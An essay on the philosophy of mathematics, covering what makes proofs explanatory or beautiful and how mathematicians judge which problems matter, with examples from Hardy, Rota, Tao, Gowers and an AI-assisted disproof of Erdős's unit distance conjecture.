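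But it isn't clear what the characterizing property is, since every evenly spaced list balances around its middle. The induction also adapts to 3, 7, 11, 15 once someone supplies the new formula. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu found a proof in real analysis that mathematicians regard as explanatory but that doesn't fit Steiner's account.

Kitcher's later theory is that explanation unifies. The best way to organise knowledge is to derive as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, provided the patterns are not too loose. On a simple count, induction does very well, because the same pattern also proves the formula for the sum of squares and many other theorems, while the proof that doubles the list works only when the columns have equal sums. One could reply that the pattern of induction is too loose, since each proof needs different algebra. Kitcher's theory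 was never meant to rank single proofs, and when Hafner and Mancosu applied it to methods for real closed fields (the subject of Brumfiel's book), the results contradicted mathematicians' judgments.

*Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs* (Lange, 2016) argues that asking why a theorem holds means asking for a proof that traces whatever is striking about the theorem to a similar feature of the setup. The simple pairing handles even and odd *n* separately and gets the same formula both times, which looks like a coincidence. The doubled list shows why the formulas match, because in both cases the numbers balance around (*n* + 1)/2, whether or not that midpoint is on the list. Lange now gives induction some credit too, since it treats every case alike except the first.

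This is the only one of these accounts that distinguishes between the two versions of the pairing proof, which is a point in its favour. But Lange admits that, before reading the clumsier proof, nobody would find it remarkable that one formula covers both even and odd *n*, so what is striking depends on what the reader has just seen.

Michael Resnik and David Kushner took this dependence on the reader further in 1987, doubting that proofs explain in any sense beyond giving people information relevant to their interests. Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos are less sceptical, and define an explanation as whatever produces understanding. On their account, an explanatory proof is likely to direct attention to the important step, help the reader organise what they know, and avoid overloading working memory. D'Alessandro and Lehet, in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, also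 tie explanation to understanding, but think understanding comes from meeting specific explanatory aims and not only from well-organised knowledge.

On views like these, Brown and the critics of induction can both be right, but about different readers. A pupil who can see the columns but doesn't know induction will learn more from the doubled list, while a logician who thinks of numbers as built up one at a time may not. Wilhelm, by contrast, holds that one proof can be objectively more explanatory than another.

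### Do mathematicians agree about which proofs explain?

Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, tested this with nine proofs of one simple fact: if *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6 = 2*x* − 2, then *x* is 1 or 4. They recruited 38 research mathematicians, 16 from the University of Auckland and 22 from Rutgers. Each saw 20 random pairs of proofs and, for each pair, chose the proof that better explained why the statement holds, which gave 760 judgments. The researchers told them not to focus on how a particular audience might receive the argument.

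The researchers calculated a score for each proof from these choices. To measure agreement, they repeatedly split the mathematicians into two random halves, scored the proofs separately for each half, and correlated the scores. The average correlation was 0.947, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores from Auckland and Rutgers correlated at 0.909, and those from pure and applied mathematicians at 0.957.

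These figures compare group averages, so two individual mathematicians might disagree much more often than one would expect from the figure of 0.947. A computer calculation in the set, which showed only that the solutions are very near 1 and 4, came last, as one might expect. None of the nine was a proof by induction.

Some of the rankings went against the view, common among philosophers, that pictures tend to explain and proofs by contradiction don't. The picture proof, which reshapes a cube into a box, came second to last with a score of −1.97, while the proof by contradiction scored 0.78. A gap of that size means the proof by contradiction should win about 94% of direct comparisons between the two. There was only one example of each kind, so the result can't settle anything about pictures in general.

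Presentation also affected the scores. The top proof, at 1.52, factorised the equation in a few lines of ordinary prose. Another used the same algebra but set out every small step in two columns, and scored −0.18. If mathematicians were judging only the underlying argument, the two should have scored about the same. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the extra detail got in the way of expert readers. That fits the sceptics' view. The agreement among the 38 mathematicians fits it too, because they all knew this kind of algebra well and were in effect one audience. If the sceptics are right, mathematicians should agree less about proofs in specialised fields.

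By contrast, an earlier study by Inglis and Andrew Aberdein found no evidence of strong agreement when 112 mathematicians rated how well each of 20 adjectives described a single proof. But "explanatory" was not among the adjectives, and people are usually more consistent when they compare two things than when they rate one alone.

### The four-colour theorem and human understanding

Appel and Haken's 1976 computer proof of the four-colour theorem is the standard example of a proof that mathematicians accept but many find unexplanatory. Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours to give neighbouring regions different colours, and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of more than a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then checked that, whichever arrangement it contained, the map could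 be shrunk to a smaller one that also needs five colours. This contradicts the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs five colours.

Other mathematicians later cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version for the proof checker Coq, so there is little doubt about the result. The strategy is also easy to understand, but the proof doesn't explain why all the arrangements pass the test.

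Lange has a smaller example of the same problem. If you type three digits in a line on a calculator keypad forwards and then backwards, as in 123321, the result is always divisible by 37. One way to prove this is to check all sixteen such numbers. A better proof uses the fact that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so they can be written as *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*. The number is then 1221 × (91*a* + 10*d*), and 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37. Nobody has found a comparable reason that covers every case of the four-colour theorem.

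In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston wrote that the controversy over the computer proof of the four-color theorem reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about its correctness. He thought mathematicians should ask how they advance people's understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of the answer. He was drawing on his early work on foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers), where he proved theorems so quickly that other people left the field, although plenty remained to be done. He came to think that they had wanted to understand the subject, and that his forbidding papers hadn't helped them.

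### A disproof by AI and its human digest

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement beats *n* by a fixed power, so even *n*^1.001 pairs would be impossible for large enough *n*. In May 2026 an internal model at OpenAI disproved this. Nine mathematicians then worked through the proof and published a shorter version, with comments from each of them, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

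In both versions the points are complex numbers, and the aim is many steps of length 1 between them. Primes can supply such steps. The prime 5, for example, splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), where *i* is the square root of −1, and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has length 1. Erdős's grid uses more and more such primes in one number system. The model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems, in which each prime splits into more and more factors. If *f* is the size of the system, there are at most *A*^*f* points and on average at least *B*^*f* steps from each, where *A* and *B* are fixed and *B* is greater than 1. The number of steps per point is therefore at least a fixed positive power of the number of points, which Erdős had thought impossible.

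The model's proof was already correct. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that a team has since written most of it in Lean, in 14,831 lines, assuming two older theorems.

The digest simplified the argument. In the model's version, each pair of prime factors offered only two choices, so the proof needed many primes and had to balance their number against the complexity of the number systems in which they all split. After reading this, Will Sawin realised that a single prime is enough if the proof uses high powers of its factors. Powers up to *k* give *k* + 1 choices per pair, and *k* can be as large as necessary without changing the number systems, so no balancing is needed. Alon and colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. They also split the proof into a statement about lattices and a statement about numbers of length 1, which shows how many steps the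 construction needs. Their simple version gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which Sawin soon raised to 1.014114 (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*).

Sawin also explained why experts had missed the idea. Taking more and more points from any single number system of the right kind just gives Erdős's old bound again. Nothing suggests that changing the system would help, so experts had little reason to try a sequence of them. He then found serious obstacles in two related problems, one about the number of different distances and one about points in three dimensions, because each prime contributes far less there. This is close to what Steiner asked for, since it shows how the result changes when we change the problem.

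Other additions connected the proof to earlier work. The digest traces the proof's main ideas to several groups of number theorists, and Melanie Matchett Wood complained that the AI's paper had not properly cited closely related work. These connections help readers see which parts of the proof are new, but they don't explain why the theorem is true.

The AI supplied some of the understanding as well as the proof. Arul Shankar found the original "a clean execution of a very beautiful idea" and quite well written, although people had already used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition. The model's working notes also contain some of the motivation, including the idea that very complicated number systems might yield counterexamples. The digest explains the result mainly to people with some graduate training in number theory, and Timothy Gowers, who co-wrote it, said that he lacked the background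 to assess the proof in detail.

Thomas Bloom asked whether the disproof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered with "a moderated yes". The disproof showed that number theory is much more relevant to such questions than mathematicians had suspected. But it introduced no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

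## Is mathematical beauty in the proof, in the mind, or in ease of understanding?

Arul Shankar praised the AI disproof of Erdős's conjecture for the beauty of its idea, and mathematicians often talk this way. *Reflecting on beauty* (2024) observes that the hope of reaching a beautiful result, or proving one elegantly, often motivates their research more than any expected use. What they mean by beauty is less clear. It could be a quality of the proof, which Shankar noticed, or the response of a mind that has understood something. It could also be a pleasant feeling that people get whenever something is easy to take in, in which case the praise may reflect the reader's experience more than the mathematics.

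### Unexpected, inevitable and economical

Hardy wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* that "there is no permanent place in the world for ugly mathematics". His two examples of beauty were Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes and the ancient proof that √2 is irrational, meaning that it is not a ratio of whole numbers. Suppose √2 = *a*/*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers with no common factor. Then *a*² = 2*b*², so *a*² is even, and so is *a*. Writing *a* as 2*c* gives 4*c*² = 2*b*², so *b*² = 2*c*² and *b* is even too. This contradicts the assumption that *a* and *b* have no common factor.

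Hardy thought that proofs like the one that √2 is irrational were unexpected, inevitable and economical. It is surprising that a question about odd and even numbers can rule out infinitely many fractions. Once we have written down the first equation, the conclusion is inescapable. The proof also needs very little mathematics and no list of cases. Hardy disliked lists of cases, which was one reason he ranked chess problems below theorems. A chess problem can be surprising, and every piece is needed, but its solution usually involves many variations. It is also trivial, and Hardy thought a theorem's beauty depended a good deal on its seriousness.

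Hardy believed that mathematicians discover a reality outside themselves, which fits the view that beauty belongs to the proof. But of his three qualities (unexpectedness, inevitability and economy), only economy looks like something a proof could have on its own. A proof is unexpected only to somebody who expected something else. Inevitability can't just mean that the conclusion follows, because that is true of every valid proof, so Hardy must have meant how the argument strikes a reader.

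Surprise alone doesn't make a result beautiful, either. The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota cited the discovery that some high-dimensional spheres support more than one version of calculus. This astonished people in the 1950s, but Rota said nobody thought to call it beautiful. Michael Monastyrsky later called John Milnor's construction of these spheres beautiful, so Rota was wrong about "nobody", though his general point still holds.

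### Beauty as enlightenment

Rota (1997), in *The Phenomenology of Mathematical Beauty*, concluded that mathematicians call a theorem beautiful when it enlightens them, which happens when they see how it fits with the mathematics around it. They avoid saying so because enlightenment is vague and comes in degrees, which makes it embarrassing to admire in a subject where statements are either true or false. Rota also noticed that universities teach art appreciation but not the appreciation of mathematical beauty. His theory helps explain this, because if beauty is enlightenment, people can appreciate it only by learning the mathematics.

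Rota (1996), in *Indiscrete Thoughts*, found beauty in definitions and theorems as well as proofs, but thought it lay most often in one brilliant step of an otherwise ordinary proof. A beautiful theorem may have an ugly proof, and mathematicians then look for a better one. He also claimed that only beautiful theorems have beautiful proofs. That seems doubtful, because counting the colours of the squares gives a beautiful proof that 31 dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing, though the result itself is hardly beautiful.

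*Mathematical Beauty, Understanding, and Discovery* (2015) criticizes Rota for never explaining what "enlightening" means, and proposes that a theorem or proof is beautiful when it provides understanding. A sense of beauty could then help mathematicians choose which hypotheses to pursue. But a page of routine algebra can help a student understand why two formulas agree, and few people would call it beautiful. People may also find beauty in things they only partly understand. *When a proof feels beautiful (Even if you don't completely understand it)* (Inglis, 2026) asks whether appreciating a proof's beauty requires fully understanding it.

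In 2014, the neuroscientist Semir Zeki and colleagues asked 15 mathematicians to rate 60 equations from −5 (ugly) to 5 (beautiful), and later scanned their brains while they looked at the equations again. The mathematicians also rated how well they understood each equation. They tended to find equations more beautiful when they understood them better, but not always. A dozen people without mathematical training understood few of the equations but still found some of them beautiful, perhaps because of how the equations looked on the page.

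The medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, was more active the more beautiful a mathematician found an equation. Zeki had earlier found activity there when people enjoyed paintings and music. This suggests that mathematicians who call an equation beautiful feel something like aesthetic pleasure, and don't just mean that it is informative. But the same region also responds to rewards such as food and money, so its activity can't show what prompts the pleasure.

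### Kant and the extra line

Immanuel Kant mostly denied that mathematical objects could be beautiful. A circle helps us solve many problems, but he thought our pleasure in this was intellectual approval. But in one short passage of the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), he allowed that a proof might be beautiful. Cattani (2025) notes in *The Beauty of Mathematical Proofs in Kant’s Critical Philosophy* that Kant never addressed the question systematically, though in *Beauty in Proofs* Breitenbach builds a full account from the passage.

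Her main example is Thales' theorem. If the corners *A*, *B* and *C* of a triangle lie on a circle and *AC* is a diameter, then the angle at *B* is a right angle. To prove it, draw a line from the centre to *B*. This makes two smaller triangles, each with two sides equal to the radius and therefore two equal angles. Call these angles *α* in one triangle and *β* in the other. The large triangle then has angles *α*, *β* and, at *B*, *α* + *β*. These add up to 180°, so 2*α* + 2*β* = 180° and the angle at *B* is 90°.

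The definition of a circle or a triangle doesn't specify the extra line that a proof may need. According to Breitenbach, the imagination plays with the figure, trying things out, and the understanding then recognises the one the proof needs. No rule guarantees that imagination and understanding will fit together. On this view, beauty is the pleasure we take in that fit, so we are responding directly to our own thinking and only indirectly to the proof. This explains rather well why a brilliant step seems beautiful and a mechanical search through cases doesn't.

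Kant thought mathematics relies on our ability to picture things in space and time, but many modern proofs don't. Breitenbach accepts that denying the beauty of those proofs would be arbitrary, and suggests that creative work with symbols can produce the same pleasure. She also thinks students can recreate the process of discovery when they study a proof. But pleasure in one's own creative thinking is hard to separate from pride. In *Math, Beauty, and Ego*, A.T. (2026) describes how John Conway spent six weeks thinking about the beauty of the surreal numbers, a number system he had discovered, and about how clever he had been to discover it.

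A larger difficulty is that mathematicians also find beauty in theorems apart from their proofs. In 1988 the writer David Wells asked readers of *The Mathematical Intelligencer* to score 24 theorems for beauty from 0 to 10, and published the results in 1990. About seventy people replied. Leonhard Euler's equation *e*^(*iπ*) = −1 came first with an average of 7.7, and the theorem that there are infinitely many primes scored 7.5. The four-colour theorem came ninth with 6.2, despite its computer proof. A Kantian could say that these readers admired something else and wrongly called it beauty, but then the account no longer describes what mathematicians mean by beauty.

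### Beauty as a feeling of ease

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily a person's mind takes something in. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) propose in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* that the more easily people can process an object, the more beautiful they find it. On this theory, symmetry, clear contrast and familiarity please us because they make things easier to process.

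In one experiment they review, people looked at slightly blurred pictures of everyday objects, such as a desk or a bird. Before each picture, the researchers flashed an outline too briefly for anyone to notice. When the outline matched the picture, people recognised the object faster and liked the picture more. In other experiments, easy pictures produced more activity in the muscle people use to smile within three seconds, before anyone had given a rating.

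Another experiment tested whether people rely on the ease itself or on the pleasant feeling it causes. The researchers played background music while people rated pictures, some of which followed a related word that made them easier to process. People who were told that the music might affect how easily things came to mind still preferred the easier pictures, but those who were told that it might affect their feelings did not. The second group apparently attributed the pleasant feeling to the music and stopped using it to judge the pictures.

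Ease can also make a statement seem true. Reber and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to believe a statement if it rhymed or if its print stood out clearly from the background. In *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008) looked for a similar effect in arithmetic. In two experiments, they showed people additions made of dot patterns and asked them to decide quickly whether each was correct. People accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect additions when the patterns were symmetrical. If symmetry had only helped them to count, they should have accepted fewer of the incorrect ones.

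Judging a proof is very different from making a snap decision about dots. Reber and colleagues define beauty as a pleasure that comes without reasoning, and they distinguish it from aesthetic value, which a work of modern art can have without pleasing anyone. A mathematician who calls a proof beautiful after studying it for a week may be judging something closer to aesthetic value.

### Simple proofs and hard ones

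Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, found that beauty and simplicity were almost entirely unrelated in mathematicians' ratings of proofs, whereas simple proofs should tend to be beautiful if ease makes things beautiful. They asked more than 250 mathematicians to rate how well each of 80 adjectives described a proof they had recently read or refereed. They then grouped adjectives that tended to go together into four main dimensions, which they called aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. "Beautiful" belonged to the aesthetic dimension, with "elegant", "ingenious", "striking" and "deep", while "simple" belonged to the intricacy dimension, at the opposite end from "dense" and "difficult".

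This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the fluency theory, but part of the result supports the theory. "Unpleasant", "confusing" and "tedious" were associated with "difficult", so the mathematicians seemed to dislike proofs that were hard to process. But the absence of these faults did not lead them to call a proof beautiful.

Reber and colleagues reply better that ease gives the most pleasure when it comes as a surprise. Your dentist seems especially familiar when you meet at an airport, but not at the dentist's office. Similarly, an easy proof of something obvious delights nobody, but Newman's short proof of the prime number theorem would have surprised readers who knew the earlier ones. This version of the theory predicts no simple link between beauty and simplicity, and it accounts for Hardy's combination of unexpectedness and economy.

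It is also much harder to refute, because someone can explain almost any judgment by supposing that the reader expected something harder or easier. Researchers could test it by asking mathematicians how hard they expect a proof to be before they read it, and how hard they found it afterwards. If it is right, the drop from expected to reported difficulty should predict their ratings of beauty better than the reported difficulty does.

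The theory must also explain why mathematicians admire hard proofs. Training is part of the answer. People without musical training prefer typical chord progressions but experts don't, perhaps because practice has made complex music easier for them to process. A proof that baffles a student may likewise be easy for a specialist. Blåsjö's *A Definition of Mathematical Beauty and Its History* describes a beautiful proof as one we can grasp as a whole while seeing what every detail is for. A reader might need weeks of work to reach that point, so a proof can be beautiful even if the first reading is painful.

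But people sometimes admire things partly because they are hard, such as a long climb. Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, cite research in which people liked things that were difficult to process, and they distinguish pleasure from interest. A hard proof could interest a mathematician for years without ever becoming easy to follow. If mathematicians also call such a proof beautiful, fluency explains only part of what they mean by the word.

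### Why studies disagree about agreement

Wells concluded from his poll that people exaggerate how far mathematicians agree about beauty. Inglis and Aberdein (2014) came to a similar view after studying a single proof. But *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock, Inglis and Tanswell, 2024) reports agreement among British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates, both within each group and between groups.

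The difference probably comes largely from the methods. Sa and colleagues used comparative judgment, the method of paired choices that Mejía Ramos and colleagues used for explanatory proofs. Suppose one mathematician scores three proofs 9, 7 and 5 for beauty, and another scores them 6, 4 and 2. Their scores differ by three points every time, but they would choose the same proof from every pair. If they rated only the first proof, we would see a 9 and a 6 and couldn't tell that they rank the proofs the same way.

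Two people can also respond to a proof in the same way and disagree about whether "charming" is the right word for it. *The beauty (?) of mathematical proofs* (2015) points out that each participant in the study with 80 adjectives described a different proof. The study therefore shows which words go together, but not whether two mathematicians would apply them to the same proof.

As with the rankings of explanatory proofs, group averages can also hide disagreement between individuals, and a formula shows how much. If the scores of any two judges have a correlation of *r*, then the average scores of two separate groups of *n* judges should have a correlation of about

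*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.2 and *n* = 20, this is 4/4.8, or about 0.83. Two mathematicians chosen at random would often disagree, while two groups of twenty would produce very similar rankings. So Wells could be right about individuals even if mathematicians share a strong tendency.

The agreement between British and Chinese mathematicians is good evidence that national culture matters little, but both groups learned much the same modern mathematics. The undergraduates' agreement with the professionals is more surprising, because their rankings should have differed if beauty depends on ease and ease depends on training. Perhaps the items were familiar enough that students and professionals both processed them easily, in which case more specialised proofs would be a better test.

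Even people with little mathematical training seem to share some impressions of mathematical arguments. In 2019 the psychologist Samuel Johnson and the mathematician Stefan Steinerberger asked members of the public how similar four short arguments, including the trick for adding up the first *n* whole numbers, were to four landscape paintings. They asked another group to compare the arguments with four pieces of piano music. People agreed about the pairings more than chance would predict, but they could have been matching complicated arguments with busy paintings, which needn't involve beauty.

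A third group rated the arguments and paintings for beauty and for nine other qualities drawn from Hardy's essay. Neuroscience News' *We like our math like we like our art* reports that elegance was the best predictor of beauty for both. Many people use the two words interchangeably, so this result is less informative than it sounds.

### Does explaining the feeling discredit it?

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from. Philosophers have used such arguments against moral beliefs. Here the argument would be that mathematicians call proofs beautiful because they find them easy to process, that being easy to process has nothing to do with real beauty, and that we therefore have no reason to trust their judgments.

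The fluency experiments are not enough to show that ease has nothing to do with beauty. Scientists can explain how eyesight works without giving us a reason to distrust it, because the explanation includes the objects we see. Similarly, a proof may be easy to follow because it is built around one idea. Reber and colleagues place beauty in the interaction between the object and the person, and do not claim it is an illusion. They say that ease depends partly on the object's real features. But it also depends on repetition, clear print and hints that nobody notices, none of which are merits of a proof.

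Ease is a fair guide to truth only if it accompanies truth more often than falsehood. Suppose a trained mathematician looks at 100 arguments, of which 50 are sound. If 40 of the sound arguments feel natural but only 10 of the flawed ones do, an argument that feels natural has an 80% chance of being sound. If symmetry is equally common among right and wrong additions, the feeling it produces doesn't help distinguish them. Training could plausibly make sound arguments feel natural more often than flawed ones. Students mostly read true theorems, and when an argument that felt right turns out to have a gap, they learn from it. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach argued in 2010 that fluency is informative when most of the statements people meet are true.

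Anecdotes are weaker evidence. The mathematician Hermann Weyl kept working on a theory of gravitation for its beauty after he became convinced it was false, and physicists later used its central idea in quantum electrodynamics. Reber and colleagues note that there may have been just as many beautiful theories that turned out to be wrong. Balázs (2026), in *The Power of Beauty and Elegance*, credits a sense of beauty with guiding mathematicians through the vast number of theorems they could try to prove, but we hear more about the discoveries than the failures.

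Good intuition may not require a taste for elegance. Rota recalls a saying that Solomon Lefschetz, the head of mathematics at Princeton, never gave an entirely correct proof or made a wrong guess. This was an exaggeration, since Rota also describes him wrongly doubting a major result in algebraic geometry. But Lefschetz evidently had excellent intuition, and he told two colleagues not to bother him with their "pretty proofs".

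The feeling might not be a good guide to beauty, even if it is a good guide to truth. A mathematician can find out that a promising argument was wrong, and so learn when to trust the feeling, but no similar test can show that a proof that seemed beautiful was really ugly. This is a serious problem if proofs are beautiful regardless of how anyone feels about them. It matters less if beauty consists in the pleasure of a trained mind, as Rota's and Breitenbach's accounts suggest. Fluency would then help explain what beauty is, and knowing this would not make proofs less beautiful, just as a theory of humour doesn't make jokes less funny.

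On that view, a judgment can still go wrong if the pleasure comes from something other than the proof. In *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein report an experiment in which mathematicians tended to conform to other people's judgments of a proof's aesthetic qualities. Deferring to good judges can be sensible, as it is when learning about wine. But if mathematicians learn what is beautiful mainly from one another's reactions, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are all responding to the proof.

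## How do mathematicians decide which problems and results matter?

Mathematicians admire the proof that dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, but few would call the result important. Judgments of importance guide which problems mathematicians spend years on and which papers leading journals publish. A few well-known mathematicians have written down what they look for. Editors, referees and prize committees have to make the same judgments routinely, often in a few minutes.

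### Hilbert's requirements

In *Mathematical Problems*, the printed version of a lecture he gave in Paris, David Hilbert (1900) set out 23 problems for the coming century. He wanted a problem to be clear enough to explain to a passer-by, and hard enough to entice people without being hopeless. It should also be a "guide post" to hidden truths.

Hilbert's requirements that a problem be clear and suitably hard explain why it attracts people but not why it matters, since a good crossword meets both. Only his requirement that a problem serve as a guide post concerns significance. He thought it was often impossible to judge a problem's value in advance, because the value depends on what mathematics gains from it. He called Fermat's last theorem "apparently unimportant", yet Kummer's attempts to prove it had led to ideal numbers, which by 1900 were central to number theory.

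The first problem on Hilbert's list was the continuum hypothesis. He found it very plausible, and expected a proof to connect the whole numbers with the real numbers. Logicians later showed that the standard axioms can't settle it, and transformed set theory with the methods they invented to do so. Hilbert was right that the problem was important but wrong about what it would lead to.

### Tao's list

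Terence Tao's *What is good mathematics?* (2007) lists 21 qualities, including solving a major problem, unifying theory, clear exposition, elegance, depth, usefulness and even good public relations, and the list is not meant to be complete. Tao sees no obvious way to rank a more elegant paper against a more useful one overall. He thinks the right priorities depend on the state of the field. For example, a field full of unproved conjectures needs proofs, while one full of unrelated results needs a theory to connect them.

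Tao also noticed that mathematics that is good in one of these ways tends to produce mathematics good in others. He tentatively suggests that there may be a single notion of good mathematics, and that the items on his list are different ways of approaching it.

Tao's example is Szemerédi's theorem about evenly spaced numbers. To prove it, Szemerédi developed his regularity lemma, which says roughly that any very large network splits into a limited number of parts, with connections between most pairs of parts that look random. The lemma turned out to have many uses in graph theory (the study of networks) and computer science. Furstenberg's later proof used ergodic theory and led to new theorems there. When Green and Tao extended the theorem to the primes, they used a construction from a paper that its authors had retracted because of an unrelated error. Tao concludes that work can be valuable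 to later mathematicians without being correct in every detail.

This is one story, and Tao chose it knowing how well it had turned out. A proper test would start with, say, a hundred admired results from 1950 and a hundred ordinary ones, chosen by someone who didn't know what happened next. If Tao is right, the admired results should have led to more good work of other kinds. He accepts that such results are hard to identify without hindsight.

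### Two cultures, two ratings

Timothy Gowers's *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000) distinguishes mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems from those who mainly want to build and understand theories. Erdős was a problem-solver, while Michael Atiyah, a theory-builder, said he had practically never started with a particular problem in mind. Gowers admits that the division is too simple, and Cook's *Problem solvers and theory builders* quotes the argument from *Mathematics without Apologies* that even the most ambitious theories grew out of specific old problems. But the division helps explain why mathematicians can rate the same theorem very differently.

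Frank Ramsey proved that any large enough party must contain *k* guests who all know each other or *k* who are all strangers. For *k* = 3, six guests are enough. In one of his best-known results, Erdős showed in 1947 that about 2^(*k*/2) guests are not enough, so for *k* = 20 the party needs more than 1,024.

We can see why by tossing a coin for each pair of the 1,024 guests to decide whether they know each other. Twenty guests form 190 pairs, so the chance that the pairs all match, meaning that all twenty guests know each other or all are strangers, is 2 × 2⁻¹⁹⁰. There are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose twenty guests. Multiplying these numbers gives an average of less than 10⁻¹⁵ matching groups per party. If every party had a matching group, the average would be at least 1, so some party has none.

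The proof is short and needs almost no theory. Gowers says that theory-builders tend to call a theorem deep when it rests on a chain of other significant theorems, and this one doesn't. He values it because it showed people how to use randomness in combinatorics. Someone who understands the argument can quickly solve other problems that would seem impossible without it.

Furstenberg's structure theorem belongs to the theory-building culture. It describes how a very broad class of systems in ergodic theory are built in layers from simpler ones, and a theory-builder would value that classification for itself. A problem-solver who counted only new answers could dismiss the theorem, because its first major use was to reprove Szemerédi's theorem. But Furstenberg and his colleagues later used the same approach to prove higher-dimensional versions of that theorem, which should impress both kinds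 of mathematician.

Gowers also describes a disagreement about the importance of an unsolved problem. A simple argument shows that 4^*k* guests are always enough at Ramsey's party. For *k* = 20, that is about 1.1 trillion guests. Gowers had spent many months trying to replace the 4 with a smaller number. He considered this a major problem, but was almost embarrassed to say so, because many mathematicians would regard it as a puzzle.

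His reason was that the known proof uses only the acquaintances of a few guests and leaves out most of the party. A better bound seemed to need an argument about the whole party, and nobody had an example of one to follow. He therefore thought a solution would almost certainly introduce a major new technique. In 2023 Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe replaced the 4 with a slightly smaller number, and they did need a new technique. If they had instead found a clever trick that worked only for this problem, it would have supported those who called the problem a puzzle.

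### Judging importance in five minutes

Most mathematicians first rely on someone else's judgment of significance when they choose a thesis problem. Karl Weierstrass considered himself lucky to have found an important problem at the start of his career. Gowers worries that students who suit one mathematical culture may feel pressure to work in the other, especially in departments where a few subjects dominate. Supervisors also need problems that a student can finish in a few years, so their choices don't only reflect what they think matters most.

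For *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 87 editors, mostly in pure mathematics, and eight people who worked for publishers. He also collected 120 "quick opinions". Since the early 2000s, top journals have asked a senior expert for a quick opinion before sending a paper to a referee. The expert assumes the proofs are correct and judges only whether the results are important enough. One editor expected this to take one to five minutes. If the opinion is favourable, a less senior mathematician usually checks the proofs, which can take days or weeks.

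Journals adopted this system because submissions were growing and proofs take so long to check. As a result, a top journal may reject a paper without anyone checking whether it is correct. One editor said that most rejected papers fail because they are "not interesting enough", not because they contain mistakes. At some journals, a paper that gets past the quick opinion has an 80–90% chance of acceptance, while at others the chance is still below half.

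Experts usually express a paper's importance by naming journals it would or wouldn't suit. One expert wrote that a paper was nice enough for one journal but clearly below the level of another. Editors told Greiffenhagen that mathematicians largely agree on how journals rank. But most of these editors were senior, worked at well-regarded journals and had done well under the system. One did complain that a small group controls the top journals and favours papers that solve the group's own problems.

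Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, asked 27 editors to rate the importance of a referee's tasks from 1 to 5. The 13 who replied gave judging novelty an average of 4.7, checking correctness 4.5 and judging interest 4.3. With so few replies, the differences between these averages mean little. Ratings of interest varied most between journals, with editors of top journals rating it higher than editors of lower-ranked ones. This fits Greiffenhagen's findings. Every journal wants correct papers, but a top journal has to choose among many papers that are probably correct.

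Geist and colleagues also measured how often referees agreed about papers submitted to conferences. They used kappa, which is 0 when referees agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The one mathematics conference in the study had a kappa of 0.78, which is what referees would score if they agreed on 89% of papers when chance alone would produce agreement on half. Seven conferences in theoretical computer science scored between 0.20 and 0.56, and two journals in neuroscience and two conferences in information science averaged 0.13.

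The mathematical referees evidently agreed unusually well, but they were recommending whether to accept each paper, which depends on more than its importance. Two referees who spot the same error will both recommend rejection, whatever they think of the paper's subject. Their agreement might therefore be mainly about correctness.

Prizes also reflect more than importance. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, so the sums don't show which it thought most important. Erdős offered smaller amounts for many of his own problems, and paid Szemerédi $1,000 for his theorem, but the amounts partly reflected how hard he expected a problem to be. The Fields Medal goes only to mathematicians under 40. Prizes do show that experts can recognise a major result without journal publication. Grigori Perelman won a Fields Medal in 2006 for work that included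 a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which he had only posted online.

### Good reasons and social ones

Some reasons for valuing a problem don't depend on who proposed it or whether anyone else is working on it. The problem might connect to other problems, need a new method or expose an obstacle. For example, Felix Behrend built surprisingly large sets of whole numbers that contain no three evenly spaced numbers. These sets showed that a class of simple methods could not prove Szemerédi's theorem, so any proof would need something new.

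Other reasons depend on the people involved, such as the fame of the proposer, the chance to be first, or the prestige of beating rivals at something hard. Difficulty can be a good reason if it comes from an obstacle that also blocks other problems, as Gowers thought it did in Ramsey's problem. Multiplying two million-digit numbers by hand is also hard, but nobody would learn anything from it. Even a contest can be useful. Johann Bernoulli challenged other mathematicians to find the curve of quickest descent so that they could test their methods, and Hilbert traces the calculus of variations to this and similar problems.

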